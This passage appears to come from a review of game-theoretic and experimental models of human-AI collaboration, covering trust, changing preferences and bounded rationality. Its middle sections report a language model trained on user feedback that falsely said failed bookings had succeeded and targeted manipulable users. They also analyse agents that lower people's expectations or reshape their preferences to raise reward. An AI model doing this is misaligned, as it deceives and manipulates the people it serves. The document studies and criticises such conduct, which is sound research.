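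With the good starting estimate, the strategies did not differ significantly in trust, agreement, workload or performance (p = 0.136 for performance). The one significant difference was that people were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the non-learner (p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that the adaptive robot's adjustments made it harder to predict. With this many measures, the difference could also be due to chance.

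The adaptive robot did about equally well in both experiments, while trust in the non-learning robot was 0.73 in one and 0.42 in the other. Different people took part in each experiment, but the contrast suggests that adapting helped mainly by making up for a poor starting point. That starting point may have been very poor, because if the experiment used the same costs as the simulation, a robot with a weight of 0.5 had no reason of its own to recommend the shield in a mission where 23 of the 40 buildings contained a threat.

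An average estimate does as well as a personal one, possibly because the drone's scan usually gives a chance of a threat near 0.1 or 0.9. At 0.9, the shield is worth using for anyone whose weight on health is above 0.53, and at 0.1, only for those above 0.91. People with weights between 0.53 and 0.91 all want the same advice, which is to use the shield at 0.9 but not at 0.1, so a single estimate in that range serves them all.

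In the simulations, a mismatch between the person's and the robot's weights did little damage to trust when 30% of buildings contained a threat, but much more when 70% did. If most buildings are safe, a cautious person and a bold robot will usually agree to go straight in. Bhat and colleagues note that their participants were all students at one university, and that a good shared estimate would be harder to find for a more varied population.

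Bhat and colleagues attribute the flat performance scores to the information on the screen, which was usually enough for people to decide for themselves. People made much the same choices whatever the robot recommended. Agreement rose because the adaptive robot's advice moved closer to what they were going to do anyway, and this made them trust it more. The experiments don't show what would happen if people depended on the robot for knowledge they lacked.

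### One planner and one formula

The robot solves a decision problem for one agent. It works backwards from the last building to find the advice with the highest expected reward, and it models the person with a formula that turns trust and weights into probabilities of action. It doesn't look for an equilibrium, although the mission has most of the features of a dynamic game: two objectives, repeated moves, and a state that each move changes.

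Under the formula, the person can respond to advice but cannot plan around the robot's learning. Like the cook who waited to signal a sandwich, a strategic person might wait for the shield at a fairly safe building to convince the robot that they care about health. The robot would treat this as an ordinary choice and overestimate their caution. The experimenters did not tell participants which strategy they were working with, so participants had little reason to try to teach the robot this way, and nobody tested whether they did.

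Adopting the person's weights also removes the conflict of interest, so the adaptive robot faces much the same problem as a robot in an assistance game. The non-adaptive learner is more game-like, because it predicts one set of preferences while serving another. Bhat and colleagues argued in their early report that their behaviour model removes the robot's incentive to manipulate trust only if the two sides' values are aligned, which is not true of the non-adaptive learner and the person.

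### Agreement without better decisions

The Michigan group's next study, *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2025), dropped the assumption that reward weights are constant. It used online participants to learn how people's weights vary with the state of the mission. A robot with these variable weights earned more trust and performed better than one with constant weights, but the two have so far been compared only in simulation, without real people.

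Talking about values may not be enough to make people rely on a robot. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 17 people matched words to pictures with two robot heads. One robot linked the pictures to human experience ("it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you"), while the other commented only on the pictures' appearance. People rated the first robot as more loyal. But when it alone disagreed with their answer, they switched in 2.8% of trials, not significantly more than the 1.0% for the other robot. When both robots disagreed, people switched in 23% of trials. The sample was small. Neither robot learned or acted on the participant's own values, so the study tests the appearance of caring about values more than alignment.

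A robot that gains trust by agreeing may fail to correct mistakes. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model people who ignore an AI's advice whenever they feel confident. When unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often it has agreed with their confident judgements. Suppose people are confident in half of all cases and, without advice, are right in 80% of those and 50% of the rest. A perfectly accurate AI contradicts 20% of their confident judgements, so they follow it only 80% of the time when unsure and get 90% of the uncertain cases right. If it agreed with every confident judgement but stayed accurate in the uncertain cases, they would always follow it when unsure and get all of those cases right. The team's accuracy would rise from 85% to 90%.

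Amin and colleagues prove that a single AI model generally can't be best at both agreeing with people and correcting them, and propose switching between two models. Their system raised predicted team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI on data about real people's accuracy and confidence. They didn't test it with live teams, and the benefit depends on confident people never accepting corrections. If the people in the example accepted half of the perfect AI's corrections when they were confident, the perfect AI would also reach 90%, without endorsing any errors.

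Trust is a poor measure of team performance. In the simulations in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the worst performance. Trust doesn't measure alignment either, since a person may trust a system's competence without sharing its priorities. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found that user studies had been measuring perceived alignment with unvalidated questions. They developed a 13-item scale using ratings from 607 people and checked it with another 259. The scale distinguishes between whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether its actions reflect it. The Michigan experiments predate the scale and didn't ask people about either, but their non-adaptive learner was a robot that had learned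 people's priorities and did not adopt them. People trusted it no more than the robot that had learned nothing.

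## Preferences that change during the collaboration

In most of the models so far, an AI partner can be wrong about what a person wants but can't change what the person wants. Suppose it can, and that in the careful-or-fast job the person gives in to the AI, works fast for 99 rounds, and comes to like it, so that fast work becomes worth 2 to them and careful work 1. The pair's score on Sourbut and colleagues' alignment measure then rises from 0.57 to a perfect 1, even though the AI has not changed.

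A fixed reward function can't describe a person whose preferences change during the collaboration. An AI that learned their payoffs in the first round would keep serving a preference they no longer have, and if it learned them at the end instead, it would mistake its own effect on the person for what they had wanted all along.

People's preferences could plausibly change during a collaboration. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference had been weak or uncertain. Expectations of AI also change. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares what 19 researchers thought of generative AI before and after working with it, and finds that their views moved in several directions.

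### Adding the person's state of mind

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) propose in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* that an AI partner should track the person's state of mind and deliberately influence it. They presented this in a track for early-stage ideas at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems.

Their model is a POMDP whose state has two parts, s = (e, p). The agent can see e, the state of the task, such as positions and progress. It can't see p, the person's internal state, which may include trust, comfort and what they expect of the agent. Each action a can change both parts:

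- The task moves to e′ with probability P(e′ | e, a).
- The person's internal state moves to p′ with probability P(p′ | p, a, e, o), where o is what the agent observes, including cues such as posture or facial expression.

Waiting counts as an action, because a person may lose trust in a robot that just stands there. The reward also has two parts:

R(e, p, a) = ⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩.

The first part rewards progress on the task and the second rewards the person's satisfaction. The model keeps them separate, so somebody still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. For example, a robot that detects falling trust might slow down or explain its movements to rebuild that trust, which delays the task.

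Since p is hidden, the agent updates its belief b after every step:

new b(s′) = η × Z(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over the old states s.

T gives the probability that the action leads from s to s′, Z gives the probability of the observation in s′, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to its partner trusting it, and then makes a sudden movement. If 80% of trusting people would still trust it afterwards and 10% of distrustful people would start to, the probability of trust becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The person then steps back, which a trusting person would do 20% of the time and a distrustful one 60%. The probability of trust falls to (0.59 × 0.2) ÷ (0.59 × 0.2 + 0.41 × 0.6), or about 0.32.

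Tsoi and colleagues tested one link in this chain. Students took turns steering Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, around obstacles and watching others steer it. The researchers told each operator to drive either competently or incompetently, but did not tell the observers which. They did not define either term, except to require that operators drive safely. Perceived competence correlated with instructed competence (rank correlation 0.69 for observers and 0.78 for operators, p < 0.0001 for both).

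So people can tell good driving from deliberately bad driving. The operators' figure is less informative, because they already knew the instruction when they rated the driving. The study supports the assumption that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but very little else in the proposal. A person did the driving, so no artificial agent estimated anyone's state of mind, chose an action to influence it, or learned from a reward. The study doesn't report satisfaction or track how a person's opinion at one moment affected their next. It also gives no sign that anyone's preferences changed. The students may have wanted competent driving throughout and noticed whether they were getting it.

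### Raising satisfaction by lowering expectations

Because r_sat depends on a state of mind that the agent can change, the agent can influence its own reward. Tsoi and colleagues call the resulting problem "influential inseparability": an agent that can influence someone's mental state for the better can use the same mechanism for the worse. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. The agent's reward rises with the person's satisfaction.
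2. Satisfaction depends on how the result compares with what the person expected.
3. The agent can change what the person expects.
4. Lowering an expectation sometimes costs the agent less than improving the result.

If all four premises hold, an agent that maximises its reward will sometimes lower expectations instead of working better. The first three are part of the proposal. Tsoi and colleagues cite prospect theory for the second, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. They also suggest that an agent might aim to exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. Whether the fourth holds depends on the job, but a discouraging remark usually takes little effort.

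Suppose an agent can produce work of quality 12 with no time penalty, or of quality 16 with a time penalty of 9. Its task reward is quality minus the penalty. The person's satisfaction is quality minus expectation, with any shortfall counted twice. The person expects 14, but the agent can lower that expectation to 8 by saying the job is unusually hard.

| Agent's choice | Task reward | Satisfaction | Total |
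|---|---|---|---|
| Usual work, person expects 14 | 12 | −4 | 8 |
| Better work, person expects 14 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Usual work, person expects 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Better work, person expects 8 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

While the person's expectations are high, the agent does the better work to avoid disappointing them. Once the agent has lowered those expectations, doing the better work is no longer in its interest. The person ends up more satisfied (4 instead of 2), even though the result is worse (12 instead of 16).

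There is good evidence for the second premise, at least for competence. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 260 people planned a trip with an AI agent that was secretly played by a person. The experimenters varied how they described the agent to participants, for example as a toddler or a shrewd executive, without telling the person playing it. Participants found the agent more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the description suggested low competence. Descriptions that suggested low warmth had the opposite effect.

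In another study, people were more eager to try systems that sounded competent. A company that undersells its product may therefore lose customers, but an agent largely avoids this risk if it lowers expectations after the person has started working with it.

Low expectations may also change how people respond when a robot explains its failures. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan et al., 2025) reports two online studies with a total of 600 people, in which short videos of a robot succeeding or failing set expectations high or low. When the robot Furhat explained a later failure, people had a better opinion of it, especially if their expectations had been low. Explanations from another robot, Pepper, made almost no difference.

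Lowering expectations isn't always manipulative. UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette* describes an experiment in which Laurel Riek had people hang a banner with a robot she had programmed to make mistakes, such as dropping its end. Participants who had heard a truthful warning that the robot might malfunction recovered faster from its errors.

Requiring the agent to be honest would stop it from misleading the person, but not from choosing lower-quality work. In the example, an honest agent could tell the person to expect 12, the quality of its usual work. Usual work would then earn a total of 12 and better work 11, so the agent still wouldn't make the extra effort.

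### Whether modelling influence makes it safer

Tsoi and colleagues reply that AI systems influence people's mental states anyway, and that the danger comes from leaving this influence out of the model, because an agent may then manipulate people to raise its reward without any safeguards. If the model includes the influence, designers can analyse and limit it.

The first half of this reply has support. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. They gave it no explicit model of a user's state of mind. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users tended to react badly if it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to satisfy users by changing what they wanted, for instance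 by suggesting that the weather was a reason not to go.

The model also learned to target the users it could manipulate. In simulated therapy conversations, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, it identified them from cues in their background and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Mixing in safety training, or using other language models to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Leaving influence out of the model therefore does not prevent manipulation.

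But it doesn't follow that unmodelled influence is worse. Williams and colleagues did not compare their system with one that had an explicit model of the user, and such a model could make an agent better at manipulation. With a user model, an agent can predict that the discouraging remark will raise its reward, instead of having to discover this by trial and error.

The advantage of an explicit model is that designers can attach limits to it. Tsoi and colleagues mention a cap on how fast the agent may change someone's trust and a term in the objective to protect autonomy, but they leave both to future work. Their reply compares modelled influence that has safeguards with unmodelled influence that has none, but the published proposal models influence and rewards its use without including any safeguards.

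Designers could also have a separate monitor track the person's state of mind while the agent's reward covers only the task. This would remove the agent's direct incentive to please the person by changing them, though the agent might still change them as a side effect.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, agree that ignoring an agent's influence on preferences does more harm than good. They also explain that including the person's state of mind in the model isn't enough, because the designer must still choose which preferences count. Adding up the person's satisfaction at each moment is one such choice, and not an obviously good one.

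### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP whose state the agent can see. Their dynamic reward MDP is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S and A are the sets of states and actions, and Θ is the set of states of mind the person could have, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability of the next state and state of mind. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that someone in state of mind θ would place on the step from s to s′ under action a. Any step can be evaluated under any θ, so the notation can express what a person thinks now about how they might be treated after they have changed.

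In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state he values doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100, even for times when he would already believe them. As a conspiracy theorist, he values the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Over three steps, starting from his natural state, the totals are:

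| Preferences that judge all three steps | Never show theories | Always show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

The best policy depends on which Bob does the judging. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight answers:

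| Whose preferences count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His own at each moment | AI shows the theories | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His final ones | AI shows the theories | Ignores what he wanted before |
| His initial ones | AI leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Those he would have had without the AI | AI leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on them |
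| His own at each moment, if the AI leaves their course unchanged | AI leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| His present ones, looking one step ahead | AI leaves him alone | Limits what the AI can do, and can still reward influence |
| A set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | The designer has to choose |
| All that he could have, with none worse served than by inaction | AI leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

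The reward in *Coadaptive Value Alignment* is closest to the first answer, because it adds up the satisfaction the person feels at each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases where the AI can permanently change someone's preferences, an AI maximising this objective will change them if the new preferences bring a higher average reward and it plans far enough ahead. In Bob's case, planning three steps ahead is enough. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, since an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait that pleases a user now and disillusions them later.

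Serving a person's initial preferences can go badly, even though it seems the safest choice for Bob. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

An AI partner can obstruct a person by acting on either their earlier or their later preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe a person and a robot making soup in the video game Overcooked. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and earns 25 points. The person also gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

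Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. Carrying the plates gives them 1 point of enjoyment per soup. If they carried the onions, they would get 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 points from the first soup and about 2.8 from the second. A robot that maximised their enjoyment at each moment would therefore block the plates until the person gave up and fetched onions. A robot that served their initial preferences might block the onions in case the person came to enjoy carrying them, even when adding an onion would raise the score.

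A formula can't, in general, recognise bad influence from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second example that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges, and wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the numbers must treat them the same way.

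Bob could also game the ratings. If natural Bob knew how the AI added them up, he could rate the theories at −171 instead of −100. Showing them for three steps would then total 29, less than the 30 for doing nothing. But the other Bob could respond by raising his own rating, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two versions of Bob could keep countering each other indefinitely.

A change in a person's moral views may or may not deserve respect, depending on how it came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should ideally follow a change that reflects a well-formed view, and may have reason to ignore other changes. To tell the two kinds apart, designers need to know what caused the change, and a record of the person's choices may not show this.

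Kanwal and Tran think that the last answer in the table is too conservative, because inaction always passes its test. They would allow an AI to influence people within limits. Two of the limits bear directly on the agent that lowers expectations:

- The person's preferences may not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline policy, either at any one time or in total.
- The AI may not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs shape what they want.

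Limiting the total change matters because a cap on speed alone would only delay the agent. A cap of half a point per round on changes to expectations, for example, would still let the agent lower them from 14 to 8 in 12 rounds. The second limit, if also applied to expectations, would prevent this directly. The agent's usual work has a quality of 12, so lowering the expectation from 14 to 8 increases the person's error from 2 to 4, while lowering it to 12 removes the error.

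Kanwal and Tran also require that the person, looking back, endorse what happened. On its own, this requirement would permit turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so the other limits must rule that out. Someone must also choose the baseline, and they suggest that for an AI tutor it might be a human tutor rather than no tutor. They present the framework as a sketch and don't test it.

### Judging the whole collaboration

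Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, want designers to judge an AI partner by the whole course of the joint work. In their example, a developer at first relies on a coding assistant, grows cautious after some wrong answers, and starts to rely on it again when it proves dependable. The usual way of training such an assistant maximises a learned score r̂(x, y) for each output y to a request x, and takes no account of this history. Chen and colleagues would maximise the expected total of

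r*(x, aᴴ, aᴬ; τ)

over all the steps, where aᴴ and aᴬ are the person's and the AI's actions and τ is everything that has happened so far. They call the two complementary if this reward is higher than either could get by acting alone.

The two approaches can favour different assistants. Suppose two of an assistant's ten suggestions contain bugs. If the assistant always sounds certain, the developer likes every suggestion (1 point each) but stops checking and misses both bugs. If it flags three suggestions as uncertain, including the two with bugs, the developer likes those three less (0.5 points each) but checks them and fixes the bugs. Scored one output at a time, the confident assistant is ahead, 10 to 8.5. If each missed bug later takes away 5 points, the confident assistant's total drops to 0, while the other's stays at 8.5.

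The formula doesn't settle whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues prove that a reward that depends on the history can express any of their eight answers, so r* could stand for any of them. In the coding case, it helps that Chen and colleagues name correct, maintainable code with appropriate human oversight as the goal. Whether code is correct doesn't depend on the developer's mood or expectations, so an assistant rewarded for correctness gains nothing by making the developer easier to please. Such a goal helps less when the person's taste is the standard, as in planning a holiday.

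Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding long-run results creates a different risk. To improve the work, an AI system might shape a user's beliefs, trust or attention in ways the user never endorsed, for example by withholding information or making them sceptical. They respond, much as Tsoi and colleagues do, that this risk strengthens the case for studying such systems. That is a fair argument for research, but it doesn't show that the objective is safe to use. An assistant trained this way could learn to exaggerate the risk of bugs so that a careless developer checks more often, which would improve the code but mislead the developer. Chen and colleagues' proposal draws on a workshop with 70 participants and includes no experiment.

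## What the models assume about people

Each model of a human-AI team includes some account of what the person wants and how they choose. These accounts differ, and so do the kinds of misalignment that the models predict:

| Model | Who knows the person's goal | Is it fixed? | How rational is the person? | Who adapts | Solution concept | Misalignment predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Lee's goal alignment | The person; the AI may learn it through conversation | Not necessarily | No formula; trust guides choices | Both in theory, only the person in the experiments | None | An unexpected goal costs the AI trust, even if it performs well |
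| Assistance games | Only the person | Yes | Perfectly, or with random errors | The robot learns, the person may teach | Best joint pair of policies | The robot serves the wrong goal because its prior or its model of the person is wrong |
| Partial adaptation | Both | Yes | Best response to payoffs they may have wrong | The person, one robot action at a time | Stackelberg, robot leads | Disagreement until the person learns what the robot can do |
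| Shared control with mutual learning | The person; the robot estimates it | Yes | Best response, given beliefs about the robot | Both | Nash | Each side misreads the other's goal |
| Machines that steer | The person; the machine needs only its own cost | Yes, prescribed | Minimises a visible cost | Both | Nash, Stackelberg and others, depending on how the machine learns | The machine moves the person to its own optimum |
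| Search missions | The person; the robot infers it | Yes | Follows advice as often as they trust it, otherwise usually chooses well | The person's trust, and one version of the robot | Single-agent optimisation | Advice based on other priorities lowers trust |
| Coadaptive value alignment | The person, at each moment | No | Judges results against expectations | Both | Single-agent optimisation | The AI makes the person easier to please |

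Most of these models assume that people act as well as they can, given what they know. This assumption can greatly affect the results. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot has no reason to defer to the person once the person errs too often.

### Random mistakes

The simplest way to relax the assumption is to let people err at random. In their 2026 work on assistance games, Li and colleagues give a condition under which the robot can still identify the person's true goal θ*. For every other goal θ, the evidence has to keep growing without limit:

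Σ log [π(a | θ*) ÷ π(a | θ)] → ∞,

where π(a | θ) is the probability that someone with goal θ would do what the person did.

Suppose that in each round the person picks one of two ingredients, worth 1 if it suits their meal and 0 if it suits the other meal. With a rationality of β = 1, they pick the right one 73% of the time. A robot that starts undecided between the two meals needs six or seven rounds, on average, to become 95% sure of the person's meal. At β = 0.1, the person picks the right one 52% of the time, and the robot needs nearly 600 rounds.

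The prediction that the robot can learn the goal still holds when the person makes random errors, provided the robot knows how error-prone the person is. But the robot and the person may still be misaligned when the task ends. This result comes from a calculation, and Li and colleagues used simulated people in their tests.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

In a Nash equilibrium, each side is right about what the other will do. Level-k models drop this requirement. A level-0 player ignores the other side, a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 player, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 player, and so on.

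In the careful-or-fast job, a level-0 person works carefully and a level-0 AI works fast, because those are their preferences. A level-1 person expects the AI to work fast, and so works fast too. A level-1 AI expects the person to work carefully, and so works carefully too. If these two are paired, each follows the other's preference instead of its own, so they fail to match and both get nothing. They would match if one of them reasoned exactly one step further than the other.

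Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, describe a robot that estimates a person's level during a shared task:

1. Before the task, the method computes how a person would act if they ignored the robot, then the robot's best response, then the person's best response to that, until it has five policies for each side.
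2. During the task, the robot works out how the system would have moved under each of the five human policies, and measures how far each prediction was from the actual motion.
3. It adds up each policy's errors and gives the policy a probability proportional to exp(−β × total error). With β = 1, for example, three policies with total errors of 1, 2 and 3 would get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
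4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the next fraction of a second, allowing for all five possibilities.

The robot doesn't need to measure the person's force, because it sees the effect in the motion.

Ascencio Trejo and colleagues tested this only in simulation. In a standard nonlinear control problem, the estimated probabilities came close to the true ones within eight seconds. The estimates were less accurate with a simulated two-joint robot arm. After a minute, its estimated probability was 0.36 for a level that the simulated person was using 83% of the time.

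In the first task, the robot's accumulated cost was 40% lower than if it had responded only to the most likely level, and 28% lower than if it had averaged its stored responses to all the levels. The simulated person worked slightly harder than with either alternative, while the robot worked much less. Both alternatives also used the estimated levels, so the comparison doesn't show whether estimating them is better than assuming a rational person.

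The simulated people also used the same five policies that the robot chose between. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that five levels are enough to describe human strategic behaviour, but they did not test the method on real people.

In the one-variable pushing game, an observer could easily spot a person who ignores the robot but could hardly tell the higher levels apart, because their gains are nearly equal. Suppose the person and the robot share a cost function of 6x² plus the squares of both their inputs. A person who ignores the robot uses a gain of √6, or about 2.45. The robot's best response is 1.79, the person's best response to that is 1.733, and the equilibrium is 1.732.

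A gain of 2.45 also fits a person who takes full account of the robot but wants the pair to put a weight of 12 on the error instead of 6. The robot should use a gain of 1.79 with the first person and 2.45 with the second. Ascencio Trejo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the goal stays fixed and the robot already knows it.

Under level-k reasoning, a person and a robot sharing control may not start at a Nash equilibrium, and the robot has another way to misread the person's goal. In assistance games, a person who acts as if alone is at level 0, and teaching the robot requires a further step of reasoning. Milli and Dragan analysed the mistake a robot makes when it expects a level-0 person to teach it.

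The Nash prediction can still hold if the game is repeated. In the bar experiments, a person's successive best responses to the slow machine match the choices that successive levels of reasoning would produce, and participants ended up near the equilibrium. People who think only one step ahead can reach the equilibrium by trial and error, so their depth of reasoning matters most when there is little time to adjust, as in a first meeting at a narrow doorway.

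### Gains, losses and small chances

People also judge risky outcomes differently from a machine that maximises an average. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which Tsoi and colleagues drew on, puts numbers on the difference. Measured from the person's reference point, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. People also treat a probability p as if it were

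w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This makes small probabilities count for more and large ones for less. The numbers are typical values from experiments with people.

Suppose a navigation assistant suggests a shortcut that is equally likely to save 15 minutes or lose 10. It saves 2.5 minutes on average, so an assistant that minimises expected travel time recommends it. The person's answer depends on when they expected to arrive:

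| | Usual route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Average time saved (minutes) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Value to someone who expected the usual time | 0 | −3.2 |
| Value to someone who expected to arrive 15 minutes earlier | −24.4 | −17.4 |

Two drivers may care equally about time and still choose differently when offered a risky shortcut. One compares the shortcut with the usual route and refuses it because the possible loss weighs more than the possible gain. The other already counts the usual route as a loss and takes the shortcut to try to avoid it. An assistant that saw the same driver make both choices might conclude that the driver's goal had changed, when only the reference point had changed.

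The robot in the search missions could make a similar mistake. For example, a person might put a weight of 0.93 on health and face a 5% chance of a gunman. The average loss from going straight in is 0.47 and the loss from using the shield is 0.7, so someone who minimised the average loss would go straight in. But under prospect theory, the person treats the 5% chance as about 11% and uses the shield. A robot that expects people to minimise the average loss would infer a weight above 0.95. The error is small here, but the robot would repeat it at every low-risk building.

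Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated what happens when agents with prospect preferences play against agents that maximise expected payoffs. They used three kinds of agent:

- The AI learns which action earns more on average.
- The "learning human" also learns from experience, but applies prospect theory when choosing.
- The "aware human" knows all the payoffs and picks its action on the assumption that the opponent will best-respond.

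Every pairing played seven simple games for 50,000 steps each, under several rules for updating the reference point.

In Waldner and colleagues' version of the Battle of the Sexes, the learning human often gave way to the AI but still tried its own preferred option about 10% of the time, which earned it almost nothing. They attribute this to a reference point far below both options, where the formula makes the difference between two gains seem small. Some of these attempts may come from the program, which chooses at random when two options seem nearly equal.

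In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so in theory each should show heads half the time. Some learning humans that could remember two rounds chose one side nine times as often as the other, yet the two players earned almost equal rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs defected, as standard theory predicts. In Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, the AI had no clear advantage over the learning human.

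Waldner and colleagues conclude that departures from equilibrium did not reliably change rewards, and leave open whether prospect preferences put people at a disadvantage. It is also unclear how many of the departures prospect theory caused, because pairs of ordinary AI agents missed the expected equilibrium in some games too. In the one-off Battle of the Sexes, the aware human got its preferred outcome against every learner because it didn't adapt, like the rigid partner in the careful-or-fast job. Prospect theory can't explain this result, because the aware human compares only outcomes it regards as certain, and the theory's formula never reverses their order.

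The two ways of matching in that job also remain equilibria, because neither involves a gamble. The equilibrium in which both sides randomise changes. If the person follows prospect theory with a reference point of zero, the AI has to choose careful 27% of the time instead of 33%. The bar game involves no gambles either, so the prediction that a machine can steer people to its own optimum is unaffected.

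### Pushing past a machine that yields

A person may also reason perfectly well and use the machine's caution against it. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, model drivers and self-driving cars that meet repeatedly, with each either yielding or pushing ahead. The drivers shift towards whatever has earned them more. They ignore small accident risks, which they can't estimate from their own experience. One of the simulated situations has these values:

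| | Driver's reward | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 65.5 | 0.078% |
| Driver pushes, car yields | 96.8 | 0.109% |
| Driver yields, car pushes | 17.9 | 0.109% |
| Both push | −69.2 | 0.147% |

If the car always yields, a driver who pushes gets a payoff of 96.8 instead of 65.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that the share of drivers who yield then falls to zero. The risk rises to 0.109%, 40% higher than when both sides are careful.

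Yielding doesn't always backfire this way. In some situations, such as changing lanes at high speed, it is safest for one side to yield and the other to push, so a car that always yields leads drivers into that pattern.

When yielding backfires, the proposed remedy is for the car to sometimes push ahead. In the example, drivers do better by pushing ahead only if the car yields in more than about 74% of encounters. If it yields slightly less often, every driver eventually yields and the risk falls to about 0.086%. The car would have to push ahead in about a quarter of encounters, including encounters with people who haven't yet learned that it might. These results come from proofs and simulations that assume people seek their own advantage.

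Some evidence suggests that real people behave this way. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo self-driving car with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of human drivers. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver.

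Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers may have been exploiting the Waymo's caution, or may have judged correctly that it brakes reliably. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo than in front of human-driven cars (9.1% against 14.4%). The cars cutting in were also typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than human-driven cars. A faster car widens the gap as it pulls away, so it can safely start with a smaller one. Alhuraish and colleagues matched cases by the speed of the car being cut off, but not by the difference in speed between the two cars.

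Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that does not always yield. Twenty-seven people each crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian approached each other, but it was never certain to. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. The experimenters started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further back after each loss, which pushed the result towards an even split, so the 57% figure is weak evidence of who was exploiting whom.

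The vehicle was also limited to 0.2 metres per second, and people behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay. The study had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it can't show whether the occasional refusal to yield made people more careful. In three cases, a safety operator had to stop the vehicle. Those pedestrians said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without one.

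People can also learn to resist a machine trying to influence them. In the driving experiments in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car tried to make people slow down. They did at first, but they passed it more often as the encounters continued.

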